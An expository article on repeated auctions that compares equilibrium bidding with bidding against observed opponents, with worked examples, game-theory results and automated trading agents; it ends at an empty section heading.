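# Equilibrium bidding versus exploiting observed opponents in repeated auctions

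## Auctions, private values and equilibrium bidding

An auction finds a buyer and a price by collecting bids. Governments use auctions to sell drilling rights and hire contractors, and websites auction each advertising slot while the page loads. In many of these markets the same bidders meet repeatedly. The economist Larionov gives the example of road authorities, which regularly award construction and maintenance contracts and often deal with the same suppliers. Such a supplier can work out its bid from theory, assuming its rivals bid as well as they can, or it can base its bid on how they bid in earlier auctions.

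The theory goes back to the economist William Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, which analysed bidding as a game, a situation in which each player's best move depends on what the others do.

### Formats, values and priors

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. A second-price auction differs only in that the winner pays the second-highest bid. *A Survey of Auction Theory* (Klemperer, 2004) explains that two open formats closely match these. In the descending auction, which Dutch flower markets use, the price falls until a bidder stops it. Each bidder decides only the price at which to call out, so this format is strategically equivalent to the first-price auction. In the ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder remains. This happens roughly when the bidder with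 the second-highest value drops out, so the winner pays about what it would in a second-price auction.

In a reverse auction, a buyer collects offers and the lowest offer wins the job. Under first-price rules, the winner is paid the amount it offered. Klemperer sees no formal difference between reverse and ordinary auctions, since a supplier's cost takes the place of a buyer's value. First-price rules are common in procurement and have spread through online advertising. Google AdSense, which sells advertising space on websites, switched from second-price to first-price auctions at the end of 2021.

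A bidder's best strategy depends on what the item is worth to it and on how much it knows about the other bidders. In the simplest model, bidders have private values, meaning that each bidder alone knows what the item is worth to it. At the opposite extreme, the item has a common value, which is the same for every bidder but which each can only estimate. For example, an oil field holds the same amount of oil whoever wins it, and each bidder has only its own geological estimate. Private values are easier to analyze because a rival's bid gives a bidder information about the competition but not about what the item is worth to it.

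A bidder cannot see rivals' values but has beliefs about them. Vickrey pictured a parlour game in which each player draws a card from a deck whose composition everyone knows, looks at it in private, and then bids. The card represents the player's value, and the deck represents the prior, the probability distribution from which a bidder believes a rival's value comes. Textbook models usually assume that all bidders share the same priors. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) instead allows two bidders to hold different beliefs about the same third bidder, and each can still work out its best bid from its own beliefs.

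### The equilibrium of a first-price auction

In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids their full value makes no profit even if they win. Bidders therefore shade, meaning that they bid below their value. A lower bid raises the profit from winning but reduces the chance of winning. A bidder's best response is the bid that best balances the two, given how the others behave.

If everyone reasons like this, each bidder's best response depends on everyone else's. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium, "the equilibrium" for short, is a set of bidding rules, one per bidder, in which each rule is a best response to the others given the priors. For any value a bidder might draw, no other bid would earn it more on average. Vickrey's description is relevant to repeated auctions because he imagined a player who has learned how the others bid, perhaps through "observation over a sufficiently large number of plays",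 and who takes their behaviour as fixed for the time being. At the equilibrium, even that player cannot gain by changing its rule.

The first-price auction has a simple solution when n bidders each draw a value uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and care only about average profit. The proof in Brown University's course notes, *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025), starts from the guess that all the other bidders bid (n − 1)/n of their value. A bidder with value v must then choose a bid b.

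It beats a given rival when (n − 1)/n times the rival's value is less than b, or in other words when the rival's value is below nb/(n − 1). Because values are uniform, the chance of that is nb/(n − 1) itself. There are n − 1 rivals with independent values, so the bidder must clear this hurdle n − 1 times, and its expected profit is

(v − b) × [nb/(n − 1)]^(n − 1)

The constant n/(n − 1) makes no difference to where the maximum lies. Dropping it, taking the derivative with respect to b and setting that to zero gives

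(n − 1) × b^(n − 2) × (v − b) − b^(n − 1) = 0

Dividing through by b^(n − 2) leaves (n − 1)(v − b) = b, and so

b = (n − 1)v/n

Expected profit is zero at b = 0 and at b = v and positive in between, so the only point where its slope is zero is the maximum. A bidder's best response when everyone else uses the rule is to use it too, so the rule is an equilibrium. Vickrey showed that it is the only equilibrium in this uniform case.

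With two bidders the rule is to bid half one's value. A bidder who draws 0.8 therefore bids 0.4. Its rival, also bidding half, will bid less than 0.4 whenever its value is below 0.8, which happens with probability 0.8. The profit on winning is 0.4, so the expected profit is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The alternatives do worse:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit if it wins | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
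| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Bidders shade their bids less when they face more rivals. Against four rivals, the same bidder offers 0.64, wins about 41% of the time and expects a profit of about 0.066.

The formula depends heavily on the priors. Vickrey also solved an asymmetric case in which one bidder draws a uniform value as before, while everybody knows the other's value exactly, say 0.8. If the second bidder always made the same bid, the first would learn to bid slightly more, so the second has to randomise, here over bids from 0.4 to 0.64. The first bidder, on drawing 0.8, should now bid 0.6, which is 50% more than in the symmetric game. Most asymmetric cases have no simple formula, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that with differing priors there may be no efficient algorithm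 for finding the equilibrium.

### Why second-price auctions are different

In a one-shot second-price auction with private values, the best bid is one's true value, whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant. Vickrey gave the argument, and Klemperer spells it out case by case. Suppose the bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.7 instead. If the highest rival bid is under 0.7, it wins and pays the same price as it would with a bid of 0.8. If the highest rival bid is over 0.8, it loses either way. The lower bid changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between the two. If that bid is 0.75, the bidder misses a profit of 0.05. A bid of 0.9 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 0.8 and 0.9, and then the bidder wins but pays more than the item is worth to it.

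A bidder with a private value in a second-price auction does not need information about its rivals. Vickrey counted this as one of the format's main advantages, since bidders can spend their effort on valuing the item instead of studying the competition. In the uniform case, a bidder with value 0.8 facing one truthful rival wins with probability 0.8 and pays 0.4 on average when it wins, so its expected profit is 0.32, the same as in the first-price equilibrium. The choice between equilibrium bidding and exploiting observed opponents therefore matters mainly in first-price auctions. It can also matter in repeated second-price auctions, because rivals may later use what they learn from a truthful bid that becomes public.

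### What repetition adds

The seller decides how much bidders get to see of earlier rounds. *Should Auctions Be Transparent?* (Bergemann and Hörner, 2010) gives examples of how much this varies. American public procurement generally has to disclose who bid and on what terms. London's bus route auctions disclose the winner and the winning bid, while auctions of mineral rights on US government land disclose only the winner. Some advertising exchanges tell every bidder the lowest bid that would have won the slot. *The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) proves that a bidder can learn to bid well much faster when the seller publishes all the bids than when it publishes only the winning one.

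Rivals can also use the record against the bidder who made it. In the two-bidder equilibrium above, anyone who sees a bid of 0.4 can double it to get the bidder's value, 0.8. This is harmless if bidders draw new values every round, but if the value persists, the rival knows it in every later round. Ortega Reichert, whose 1968 doctoral thesis Klemperer credits with the seeds of much later work, analysed two successive first-price auctions with related values, where a bid in the first reveals information about the second.

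Bidders who foresee this may bid low on purpose. Bergemann and Hörner study an endless series of first-price auctions in which each bidder's value is either high or low and never changes. They consider equilibria in which past bids matter only for what they reveal about values. When the seller publishes every bid, a high-value bidder can offer the low price in the first round, pass for a low-value bidder, and perhaps win the next round cheaply. With four bidders who value the next round at 90% of the current one, once the chance of a high value exceeds about 22%, this temptation is strong enough that no such equilibrium has high-value bidders revealing themselves at once. In the equilibrium Bergemann and Hörner construct for bidders who learn only whether they won, a high-value bidder who wins the first round gradually lowers its bid to find out how cheaply it can keep winning, while high-value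 losers hold their later bids steady.

Repeating the auction also adds equilibria. The one-round game with uniform values has a single equilibrium, whereas Bergemann and Hörner describe "a myriad" in the repeated one. The best known is bid rotation, in which bidders take turns winning at the lowest price the seller will accept. Aoyagi (2003), in *Bid Rotation and Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, shows how bidders can sustain this arrangement by threatening to return permanently to the one-round equilibrium if anyone bids out of turn.

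Bidders can earn more by taking turns than by playing the one-round equilibrium. In the two-bidder model in Vergote's *Collusion in repeated auctions*, with uniform values and no minimum price, the one-round equilibrium gives each bidder an average profit of 1/6 per round. If a coin toss decides each time who may bid, each gets 1/4. A bidder with value 1 who has lost the toss is the most tempted to cheat, since it could take the item for almost nothing. It would gain 1 now and lose an average of 1/12 (1/4 minus 1/6) in every later round, so it keeps to the arrangement only if it values profit in each round at least 12/13 as much as profit in the round before. Vergote's own scheme, in which bidders report their values to a coordinator and a high claim raises the chance of a penalty next time, raises the average to about 0.28 for very patient bidders. Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz, whose work Aoyagi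 discusses, found a scheme that needs no communication and still beats plain rotation.

"Playing the equilibrium" of a repeated auction can mean replaying the one-round equilibrium or playing an equilibrium of the repeated game itself. Replaying means bidding in each auction as if it were the only one. When values are fresh each round and every bidder does this, it is also an equilibrium of the whole series, because no bid changes what anyone does in later rounds. An equilibrium of the repeated game may instead involve disguise, punishment or taking turns, and it works only if the other bidders are playing their parts in the same equilibrium. Replaying is much easier, and it is what a bidder usually ends up doing when it applies a textbook formula round after round.

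The alternative, exploitation, drops the assumption that rivals play any equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *Bidding Agents for Online Auctions with Hidden Bids*, describe this as treating the other bidders as part of the environment. The bidder builds an opponent model by estimating from earlier rounds how rivals will bid, then chooses the best response to that estimate. They recommend this approach when the other bidders may not be rational, when nobody can compute the equilibrium, or when there are several equilibria, but they do not call either approach better in general.

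When a bidder expects to meet the same rivals again, whether it should exploit their past bids depends on how they will bid next. Suppose a single rival has never bid above 0.3. A bidder with value 0.8 who makes the equilibrium bid of 0.4 wins and earns 0.4, while bidding just over 0.3 would earn almost 0.5. If the rival has switched to equilibrium bidding, the lower bid reduces expected profit only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.30. But if the rival has noticed the lower bid and responds with 0.35, the lower bid loses and earns nothing, while a bid of 0.4 would still win.

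## The case for playing the equilibrium

A bidder who replays the one-round equilibrium does not need to predict what rivals will do next. Its bid depends only on its own value, the number of rivals and the prior, so rivals' past bids do not affect it. Auction theorists defend this policy mainly by arguing that no bidder gains by departing from it alone. Under any set of bidding rules that is not an equilibrium, at least one bidder could do better by switching. So if bidders keep revising their bids and eventually settle, they must have settled at an equilibrium.

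Jiang and Leyton-Brown accept that there are "very good reasons" to look for equilibrium bidding rules, and note that the approach assumes all bidders are perfectly rational and all of them know it. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, find the equilibrium plausible when bidders have had many chances to learn from similar auctions. In unfamiliar auctions, bidders would have to reason their way to it, and people may not reason like that. The theory is therefore more likely to hold for suppliers who meet in auction after auction, at least if they are not colluding.

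Structural econometricians, who estimate the quantities in an economic model from market data, also use the equilibrium. They can see bids but not values, so they assume that every bid is an equilibrium bid and work backwards through the bidding rule to recover the values. A bidder can build its prior the same way. Equilibrium bidding needs no record of how the current rivals behave, but it does need a prior, which Jiang and Leyton-Brown expect to come from past auctions of similar items.

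The equilibrium bidder is also hard to manipulate. A rival might bid low for ten rounds to lure a bidder into bidding low too, and then outbid it when something valuable comes up. This fails against a bidder whose rule ignores past bids. Even a rival who knows the rule cannot profit from it, because the best response to someone who bids half its value is to bid half one's own. However, a rival can profit when values persist from round to round, because old bids then reveal the current value.

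### Rivals who bid a fixed share of their value

The argument so far assumes that rivals play the equilibrium or soon will. But in the uniform case, the equilibrium bid is also the best response to many rivals who never play it.

The derivation of the equilibrium had each rival bid (n − 1)/n of its value. Suppose instead that each rival bids some other fixed share, a. A bid of b then beats a given rival with probability b/a, as long as b is no more than a, and a bidder with value v expects a profit of

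(v − b) × (b/a)^(n − 1)

The share a enters only through the factor 1/a^(n − 1), which scales the profit from every bid equally, so the best bid is still (n − 1)v/n whatever a is, as Singh shows in *Revenue Equivalence*. The bid b is capped at a because a is the highest bid a rival ever makes, and a bidder gains nothing by going above it. This cap never limits the bid when rivals overbid, because a is then above (n − 1)/n and the equilibrium bid is never higher than that.

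The table shows what this means for a bidder with value 0.8 facing one rival.

| Share of its value the rival bids | Best bid | Expected profit from the best bid | Expected profit from bidding 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% (equilibrium) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

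A rival who bids its full value halves the profit of a bidder playing the equilibrium. Even a perfect model of this rival would not help, because the equilibrium bid is already the best response. This matters because people in laboratory auctions tend to bid above the equilibrium.

The rivals can use different shares. Each share only multiplies the bidder's chance of winning by a constant, provided the bid stays below every rival's highest possible bid. The bidder does not need to know the shares either. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2015) gives an example in which Bonnie, who values a book at $150, bids against Clyde. She thinks his value is uniform between $0 and $200 and that he bids some unknown share of it, probably about 90%. Her best bid is about $75, half her value, as in the equilibrium.

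A bidder can also arrive at the equilibrium bid without believing that anyone is playing the equilibrium, if it assumes that its rivals are naive or are reasoning about naive rivals. In "level-k" models of bidding, a level-0 bidder bids at random or bids its value, a level-1 bidder best-responds to level 0, a level-2 bidder best-responds to level 1, and so on. Rasooly (2021), in *Going... going... wrong*, notes that in a first-price auction with uniform values, every level from 1 upwards bids the equilibrium amount.

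Chen and Plott, in *Nonlinear Behavior in Sealed Bid First Price Auctions*, found that existing experiments could not clearly distinguish equilibrium bidders from bidders who follow a simple linear markdown rule. Many of the bidders in those experiments may therefore have been bidding a fixed share of their value. For the same reason, good results for the equilibrium bid in such experiments are weak evidence that the other players were at equilibrium.

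### Where the result fails

As the table shows, equilibrium bidding falls short of the best response against rivals who bid so low that the cap binds. This matters less than the top rows suggest, because against one rival who bids a share a of its value, the cap binds only when half the bidder's value is more than a. Averaged over all the values the bidder might draw, best-responding gains (1/2 − a)² when a is below one half. Against a rival who bids 40% of its value, the equilibrium bidder earns about 0.197 per round, and a bidder who models the rival perfectly earns 0.01 more, or 5%. Against a rival who bids 30%, the perfect model earns the bidder 0.04 more, or 18%.

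For half of value to be the best bid, the rival's rule also has to be a fixed share of value, with no constant added. Reeves and Wellman (2012), in *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, started from various bidding rules for the two-bidder uniform auction and repeatedly computed the best response to the last one. From any fixed share, they reached half of value in one or two steps. From a share plus a constant, they only approached it gradually. The constant matters because it sets a minimum for the rival's bids. If the rival bids 0.2 plus half its value, a bidder with value 0.8 does best to bid 0.5, which earns 0.18 on average, while the equilibrium bid of 0.4 earns 0.16.

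The distribution of values matters more. The result still holds in one wider family, where the probability that a rival's value is below v is v^q for some positive q, because a again drops out as a constant. In general, though, Crawford and Iriberri show that the best response to truthful or random bidders can be above or below the equilibrium bid. For example, suppose two bidders' values are equally likely to come from the range 0 to 0.2 or from 0.8 to 1, and are uniform within each range. The equilibrium bid for a value of 0.9 is 0.35. If the rival simply bids its value, every bid from 0.2 to 0.8 wins equally often, so the best response is 0.2. It earns 0.35 on average, against 0.275 for the equilibrium bid. A bidder can therefore exploit proportional overbidding here by bidding less than the equilibrium.

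Rivals whose bids jump are exploitable for a similar reason. Suppose the rival bids only 0.25 or 0.5, and bids 0.25 when its value is below 0.5. With a value of 0.8, the equilibrium bid of 0.4 wins half the time and earns 0.20 on average, while a bid just over 0.5 always wins and earns almost 0.30. Smaller jumps can cause a different problem. Reeves and Wellman found that if bidders must choose the share of their value to bid in steps of 5 percentage points, bidding 45% and bidding 50% are both equilibria, so "play the equilibrium" no longer specifies a single rule.

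### Is the equilibrium safe?

People often call equilibrium play the safe choice, an idea that comes from two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game, meaning the average payoff when both sides play their best, whatever the opponent does. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against anybody. The guarantee holds because an opponent can lower the player's payoff only by raising its own, and it can't raise its own above what it gets at equilibrium.

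Bidders in an auction can hurt each other without gaining anything. In the earlier two-bidder uniform auction, each bidder earns 1/6, or about 0.167, per round at the equilibrium. If one of them starts bidding 0.45 every round, whatever its value, its average profit falls to 0.045 and the other's falls to about 0.048. The seller collects about half of what the two bidders give up. The rest is lost because the item often goes to the bidder who values it less.

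A bidder who cares only about this year's profit has no reason to give some of it up to reduce a rival's, but a bidder who will meet the same rival again might. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* gives the example of Boeing, which would like Lockheed Martin to make as little as possible on each defence contract because the two will compete for the next one. Reeves and Wellman analyse second-price auctions in which bidders want to reduce their rival's profit as well as raise their own. In equilibrium, a bidder who cares equally about both bids about 0.87 for an item it values at 0.8.

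The right measure of safety in games like these is the safety value, the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Damer and Gini (2017) point out in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* that outside zero-sum games the safety value can be lower than the payoff from any equilibrium. The equilibrium strategy may not even guarantee the safety value. Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, gives an example in which each player has two moves. At the equilibrium, the first player mixes its moves evenly and expects 52. If the opponent departs from the equilibrium, that mix can earn as little as 45, whereas always playing the safer move would guarantee 50.

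In a first-price auction, a bidder with value 0.8 who bids 0.4 expects to earn 0.32 against an equilibrium rival, 0.16 against a rival who bids its full value, and nothing against a rival who always bids more than 0.4. The equilibrium bid guarantees only that the bidder won't lose money, since it never pays more than the item is worth to it. No bid can guarantee more, because a rival could always bid above 0.8. The safety value is therefore zero, and bids of 0.1 and 0.4 are equally safe by this standard. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* concludes that this kind of worst-case reasoning does not help in choosing a bid.

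Tennenholtz gets a more useful answer by assuming that rivals never bid above their own values. The worst case is then that every rival bids its full value. With uniform values, this is the case a = 1 above, so the equilibrium bid guarantees the most profit. For the bidder with value 0.8 and one rival, the guarantee is 0.16, half of the equilibrium profit. With four rivals it is about 41% of the equilibrium profit, and it falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of rivals grows. Equilibrium bidding is safe in this sense, but the result relies on uniform values. In the example with values clustered near 0 and near 1, a bidder with value 0.9 gets the best guarantee by bidding 0.2, not the equilibrium bid of 0.35.

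Damer and Gini write that playing an equilibrium makes sense only if the opponent plays the same one. This is too strong for first-price auctions with uniform values, where the equilibrium bid is also the best response to any opponent who bids a constant fraction of their value that is higher than the equilibrium fraction. The warning is fairer for auctions with other value distributions.

### Right and shared priors

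Equilibrium bidding also depends on the prior being right. Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 believes that its one rival's value is uniform, and so bids 0.4. The rival's value is actually below v with probability v², so it tends to be higher than the bidder expects, and the rival knows that both values come from this distribution. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* shows that the equilibrium is then to bid two-thirds of one's value. Against such a rival, the bid of 0.4 earns 0.144 on average, about 16% less than the 0.171 earned by the correct bid of 0.53. Ignoring the record protected the bidder in the ten-round trick above, but here it would keep the bidder from noticing that its rival bids higher than the prior implies.

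The usual theory also requires the bidders to share the prior and to know that they share it. A bidder with the correct prior can sometimes do without this. If values are uniform but the rival believes they follow the v² distribution, it will overbid proportionally, at two-thirds of its value, and the best response is still to bid half. With other distributions, a rival's mistaken prior can change the best bid, so the bidder has to know what the rival believes. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* suggests requiring only that a bidder have a view of the rival's likely values and of what the rival thinks about the bidder's values. For two bidders, this leads to the same calculation. With three, the bidder also needs a view of what each opponent thinks about the other.

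Some theorists have tried to weaken these requirements. Gretschko and Mass (2024), in *Worst-Case Equilibria in First-Price Auctions*, assume that bidders know only the average of their competitors' value distribution and prepare for the worst case consistent with it. They find an essentially unique equilibrium, in which the item still goes to the bidder who values it most. *Robust Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2023) drops both common knowledge and equilibrium behaviour. The bidder rules out situations it believes will not occur and looks for a bidding rule that does well in all the others. In laboratory and field data, the resulting bids did better than the real bidders' bids.

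## The case for bidding against observed opponents

Jiang and Leyton-Brown call exploitation the decision-theoretic approach. The bidder needs to know how its rivals are likely to behave but not why, and it ignores the possibility that they will respond to its own bids. In *Honoring Michael H. Rothkopf's Legacy of Rigor and Relevance in Auction Theory*, Bordley, Katok and Keller (2010) trace the distinction between this approach and game theory to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory. They saw decision analysis as a game against nature and game theory as a game against rational individuals.

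Bidding against observed opponents suits a bidder who doubts that its rivals are rational. Rivals do not always reach the equilibrium through repetition, because bidders see one another's past bids but rarely the values behind them. The approach also suits auctions with several equilibria, such as Reeves and Wellman's auction with coarse steps, because past bids may reveal which one the rivals are using.

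Sometimes nobody can compute the equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's main example is a buyer who wants one games console and can bid in several successive eBay auctions. The winner pays roughly the second-highest bid, so in a single auction the buyer would bid its full value. With more auctions to come, winning now means giving up the chance to win at a lower price later, so the best bid is the buyer's value minus the profit it expects from the remaining auctions. Suppose the console is worth 0.8 to the buyer, and the highest rival bid in each auction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the last auction the buyer bids 0.8 and expects a profit of 0.32, so it bids 0.48 in the second-to-last auction and about 0.36 in the third-to-last.

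If every rival enters only one auction, these bids are also an equilibrium. If rivals enter several auctions and come and go at different times, Jiang and Leyton-Brown know of no general solution for the equilibrium. The buyer can still calculate its own bids, because it needs only the distribution of the highest rival bid.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown see a place for both approaches, but Rothkopf (2007), in *Decision Analysis*, believes that decision theory "dominates" game theory for bidders in standard sealed-bid auctions. One argument for this view is that if a bidder's estimate of its rivals' behaviour is correct, no bid can earn more on average than the best response to that estimate. When the rivals do play the equilibrium, the best response is the equilibrium bid, so the bidder loses nothing by starting from the estimate. The argument depends on the estimate being right and staying right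 for the next round.

### Estimating and responding

In a repeated first-price auction, the procedure has four steps:

1. After each round, record the rivals' bids, or at least the highest of them.
2. From the record, estimate G(b), the probability that the highest rival bid is below b.
3. For one's own value v, choose the bid b that maximises (v − b) × G(b).
4. Add the latest round to the record and estimate G again.

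The simplest estimate of G(b) is the share of past rounds in which the highest rival bid was below b. This works if the same rivals turn up each time. If they vary, the bidder can estimate a distribution for each rival and multiply the chances of beating each one. For example, if a bid beats each of two rivals 60% of the time, the estimated chance of winning is 36%. Multiplying assumes that the rivals' bids are independent. If both rivals are builders who buy steel from the same supplier, their bids will rise and fall together, and the true chance could be as high as 60%. When the number of rivals is unknown, Jiang and Leyton-Brown average over an estimate of how many will appear. Hidden bids and short records make these estimates harder.

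For a bidder with no record of a rival's bids yet, *Adversarial Risk Analysis* suggests starting from recent sale prices for similar items, expert appraisals and whatever the bidder knows of the rival's habits. If several distributions seem possible, the bidder can average them, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

The third step is the same calculation that produced the equilibrium in the uniform case, except that G now comes from data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

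v = b + G(b)/g(b)

where g is the density of the highest rival bid, or how fast the chance of winning rises as the bid goes up. The bidder therefore shades its bid by G(b)/g(b). It shades a lot when a higher bid would add little to its chance of winning, and only slightly when the chance is rising quickly. Against one rival who plays the uniform equilibrium, G(b) is 2b and g(b) is 2, so the shading equals the bid itself and the bidder offers half its value.

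*Adversarial Risk Analysis* shows that bidders who don't know exactly what the item is worth can use the same formula, with v replaced by its expected value, if they care only about average profit. This helps contractors, who rarely know what a job will cost. In a reverse auction, a contractor who expects the job to cost c would choose the offer b that maximises (b − c) times the probability that every rival offer is higher.

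### A rival who bids in round numbers

In the earlier example, a single rival with a uniform value bids 0.25 when its value is below 0.5 and 0.50 otherwise. The bidder does not know this rule, but after enough rounds it can see that the rival bids each amount about half the time. A bid of 0.25 or less almost never wins, a bid between 0.25 and 0.50 wins half the time, and a bid above 0.50 always wins.

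Within each of these ranges, a higher bid costs more without improving the chance of winning. The only bids worth considering are therefore just above 0.25 and just above 0.50. With a value of 0.8, the bidder can expect to earn:

- 0.40 × ½ = 0.20 from the equilibrium bid of 0.40
- 0.55 × ½ = 0.275 from a bid just above 0.25
- 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 from a bid just above 0.50

The best bid earns 50% more than the equilibrium bid. The equilibrium bid of 0.40 loses whenever the rival bids 0.50 and overpays by 0.15 when the rival bids 0.25.

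The best response isn't always to bid above the equilibrium. The table shows the expected profit from the same three policies for different values.

| Own value | Equilibrium bid | Profit from equilibrium bid | Profit from just above 0.25 | Profit from just above 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.075 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.30 |

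Bidders with a value between 0.25 and 0.75 do best by bidding just above 0.25, and those with a higher value do best by bidding just above 0.50. Averaged over all possible values, the equilibrium bid earns about 0.094 per round and the best response about 0.156, two-thirds more. The gain is large because the rival bids in coarse steps. Against a rival who rounded half its value to the nearest hundredth, the best response would earn almost nothing more than the equilibrium bid.

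### Modelling bids or modelling values

A bidder can also use the same record for the equilibrium approach, by inferring opponents' values from their bids, as structural econometricians do, and then solving for the equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown contrast this with the decision-theoretic approach, which models the bids directly.

Working backwards from bids to values gives the wrong answer for the round-number rival. In the uniform equilibrium, a bid of 0.25 means a value of 0.5, and a bid of 0.50 means a value of 1. A bidder who read the record this way would conclude that the rival's value averages 0.75, when it averages 0.5, and would prepare for a much stronger competitor than it faces. A bidder who models the bids directly avoids this mistake because it doesn't infer values from them.

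However, a model of values remains useful when the auction changes. Suppose two bidders have been playing the uniform equilibrium, each bidding half its value, and a third joins. In the new equilibrium each bids two-thirds of its value, so the old bids understate what the rivals will now bid. A bidder who had estimated the rivals' values could compute the new equilibrium. Both approaches assume that future rivals will resemble past ones, but the direct approach also assumes that they will keep bidding the same way.

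### What a gain requires

Exploiting rivals raises profit only if their departures from equilibrium change the best bid. For example, when values are uniform, the equilibrium bid is still the best response to a rival who bids 75% of its value. A bidder with a perfect model of that rival would earn no more than by bidding the equilibrium, and one with a poor model would earn less.

A rival whose bids move the best response only slightly is also hardly worth modelling, because expected profit usually changes little near its maximum. Against a rival who plays the uniform equilibrium, missing the best bid by 0.05 lowers expected profit by only 0.005, and missing it by 0.10 lowers it by 0.02. Modelling the round-number rival is worth more because the chance of winning jumps at bids of 0.25 and 0.50.

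The gain must exceed the loss from estimation error. Suppose the record after 20 rounds happens to show 11 low bids and 9 high ones. The bidder would estimate that a bid just above 0.25 wins 55% of the time and earns 0.3025, slightly more than the 0.30 from bidding just above 0.50. It would choose the lower bid, which actually earns 0.275. The mistake costs 0.025 per round, but the bidder still earns more than the 0.20 it would get from the equilibrium bid.

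Such losses are limited. If the estimated chance of winning is within 5 percentage points of the truth at every bid, a bidder with value 0.8 can misjudge the expected profit from any bid by at most 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. At worst, it overrates the bid it chooses by 0.04 and underrates the best bid by 0.04, so it earns at most 0.08 less than the best bid would. Against the round-number rival, the equilibrium bid earns 0.10 less than the best bid, so bidding on an estimate this accurate is certain to earn more. Against a rival who bids 40% of its value, even a perfect model adds only 0.01 per round on average, and a modest error could eliminate that gain.

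### From sealed tenders to trading agents

The procedure predates the software that now uses it by decades. In *A Competitive-Bidding Strategy*, Friedman (1956) worked out the best sealed bid from the previous "bidding patterns" of all possible competitors. For contracts, he also used an estimated probability distribution of the cost of the work.

Computer scientists took up the idea in the late 1990s, when they began to write programs that bid automatically. Boutilier, Goldszmidt and Sabata, in *Sequential Auctions for the Allocation of Resources with Complementarities*, studied programs that need a combination of resources and bid for them one at a time. When the auctions repeat, each program uses past winning bids to learn the distribution of the highest rival bid for each resource.

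The Trading Agent Competition, first held in the summer of 2000, made the approach better known. In each game, eight programs acted as travel agents for eight clients each, buying flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets in 28 auctions. *ATTac-2000* (Stone, 2011) describes the winner, a program that adapted its bidding during play. Its successor competed in 2001. In *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions*, Stone, Schapire and colleagues (2011) write that they dismissed the equilibrium as intractable in a game this complex. They also expected opponents to play imperfectly, so they saw a further advantage in tuning the program to how opponents had behaved in earlier rounds.

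ATTac-2001 modelled prices instead of individual rivals. It learned from earlier games how likely each hotel price was, sampled possible prices, and worked out how much an extra item would add to its profit. In an example from Stone and colleagues, a buyer values a camera alone at $50, a flash alone at $10, and the two together at $100. The buyer expects the camera to cost $40 with probability 25%, $70 with probability 50% and $95 with probability 25%. At those prices, having the flash would add $50, $30 or $10 to the buyer's profit, so the buyer should bid the average, $30.

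Stone and colleagues treated past and future games as independent draws from the same distribution. They knew this was false because the programs, including their own, kept changing between games. They still judged it a reasonable approximation. Their program, ATTac-2001, came second in the 2001 final with an average score of 3,622, against 3,670 for the winner.

A later simulation by Mahfouz, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Opponent Modeling in Auction Markets*, came closer to the repeated first-price auction. They ran 50 auctions with ten bidders and revealed all the bids after each one. Eight bidders drew their bids at random from fixed distributions. The other two learned, and valued the item more than the rest. One estimated how each rival bid and best-responded, and won 58.2% of the auctions. The other learned by trial and error without an explicit model and won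 34.5%. This is only weak evidence for opponent modelling, because Mahfouz and colleagues counted wins and not profits, and a bidder can win more often by bidding more.

Online advertising now uses the procedure on a large scale. *HOB* (2025) describes two mainstream ways of shading bids. One is to model the chance of winning and search for the bid with the highest expected profit. The other is to predict directly what fraction of its value the advertiser should bid. *Generative Bid Shading in Real-Time Bidding Advertising* (2025) also starts from expected profit, which is the winning rate multiplied by the difference between value and cost.

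Advertisers have reason to doubt that their rivals play the equilibrium. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026) quotes a 2018 report by the advertising exchange AppNexus, which found that many large buyers had not yet adjusted their bidding to first-price rules. A bidder who learns the highest rival bid after every auction, whatever it bid itself, does not need to place experimental bids. The 2026 paper describes a setting in which a bidder who always makes the best bid on its current estimates has a total regret that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. No method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

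## The case for exploiting opponents within limits

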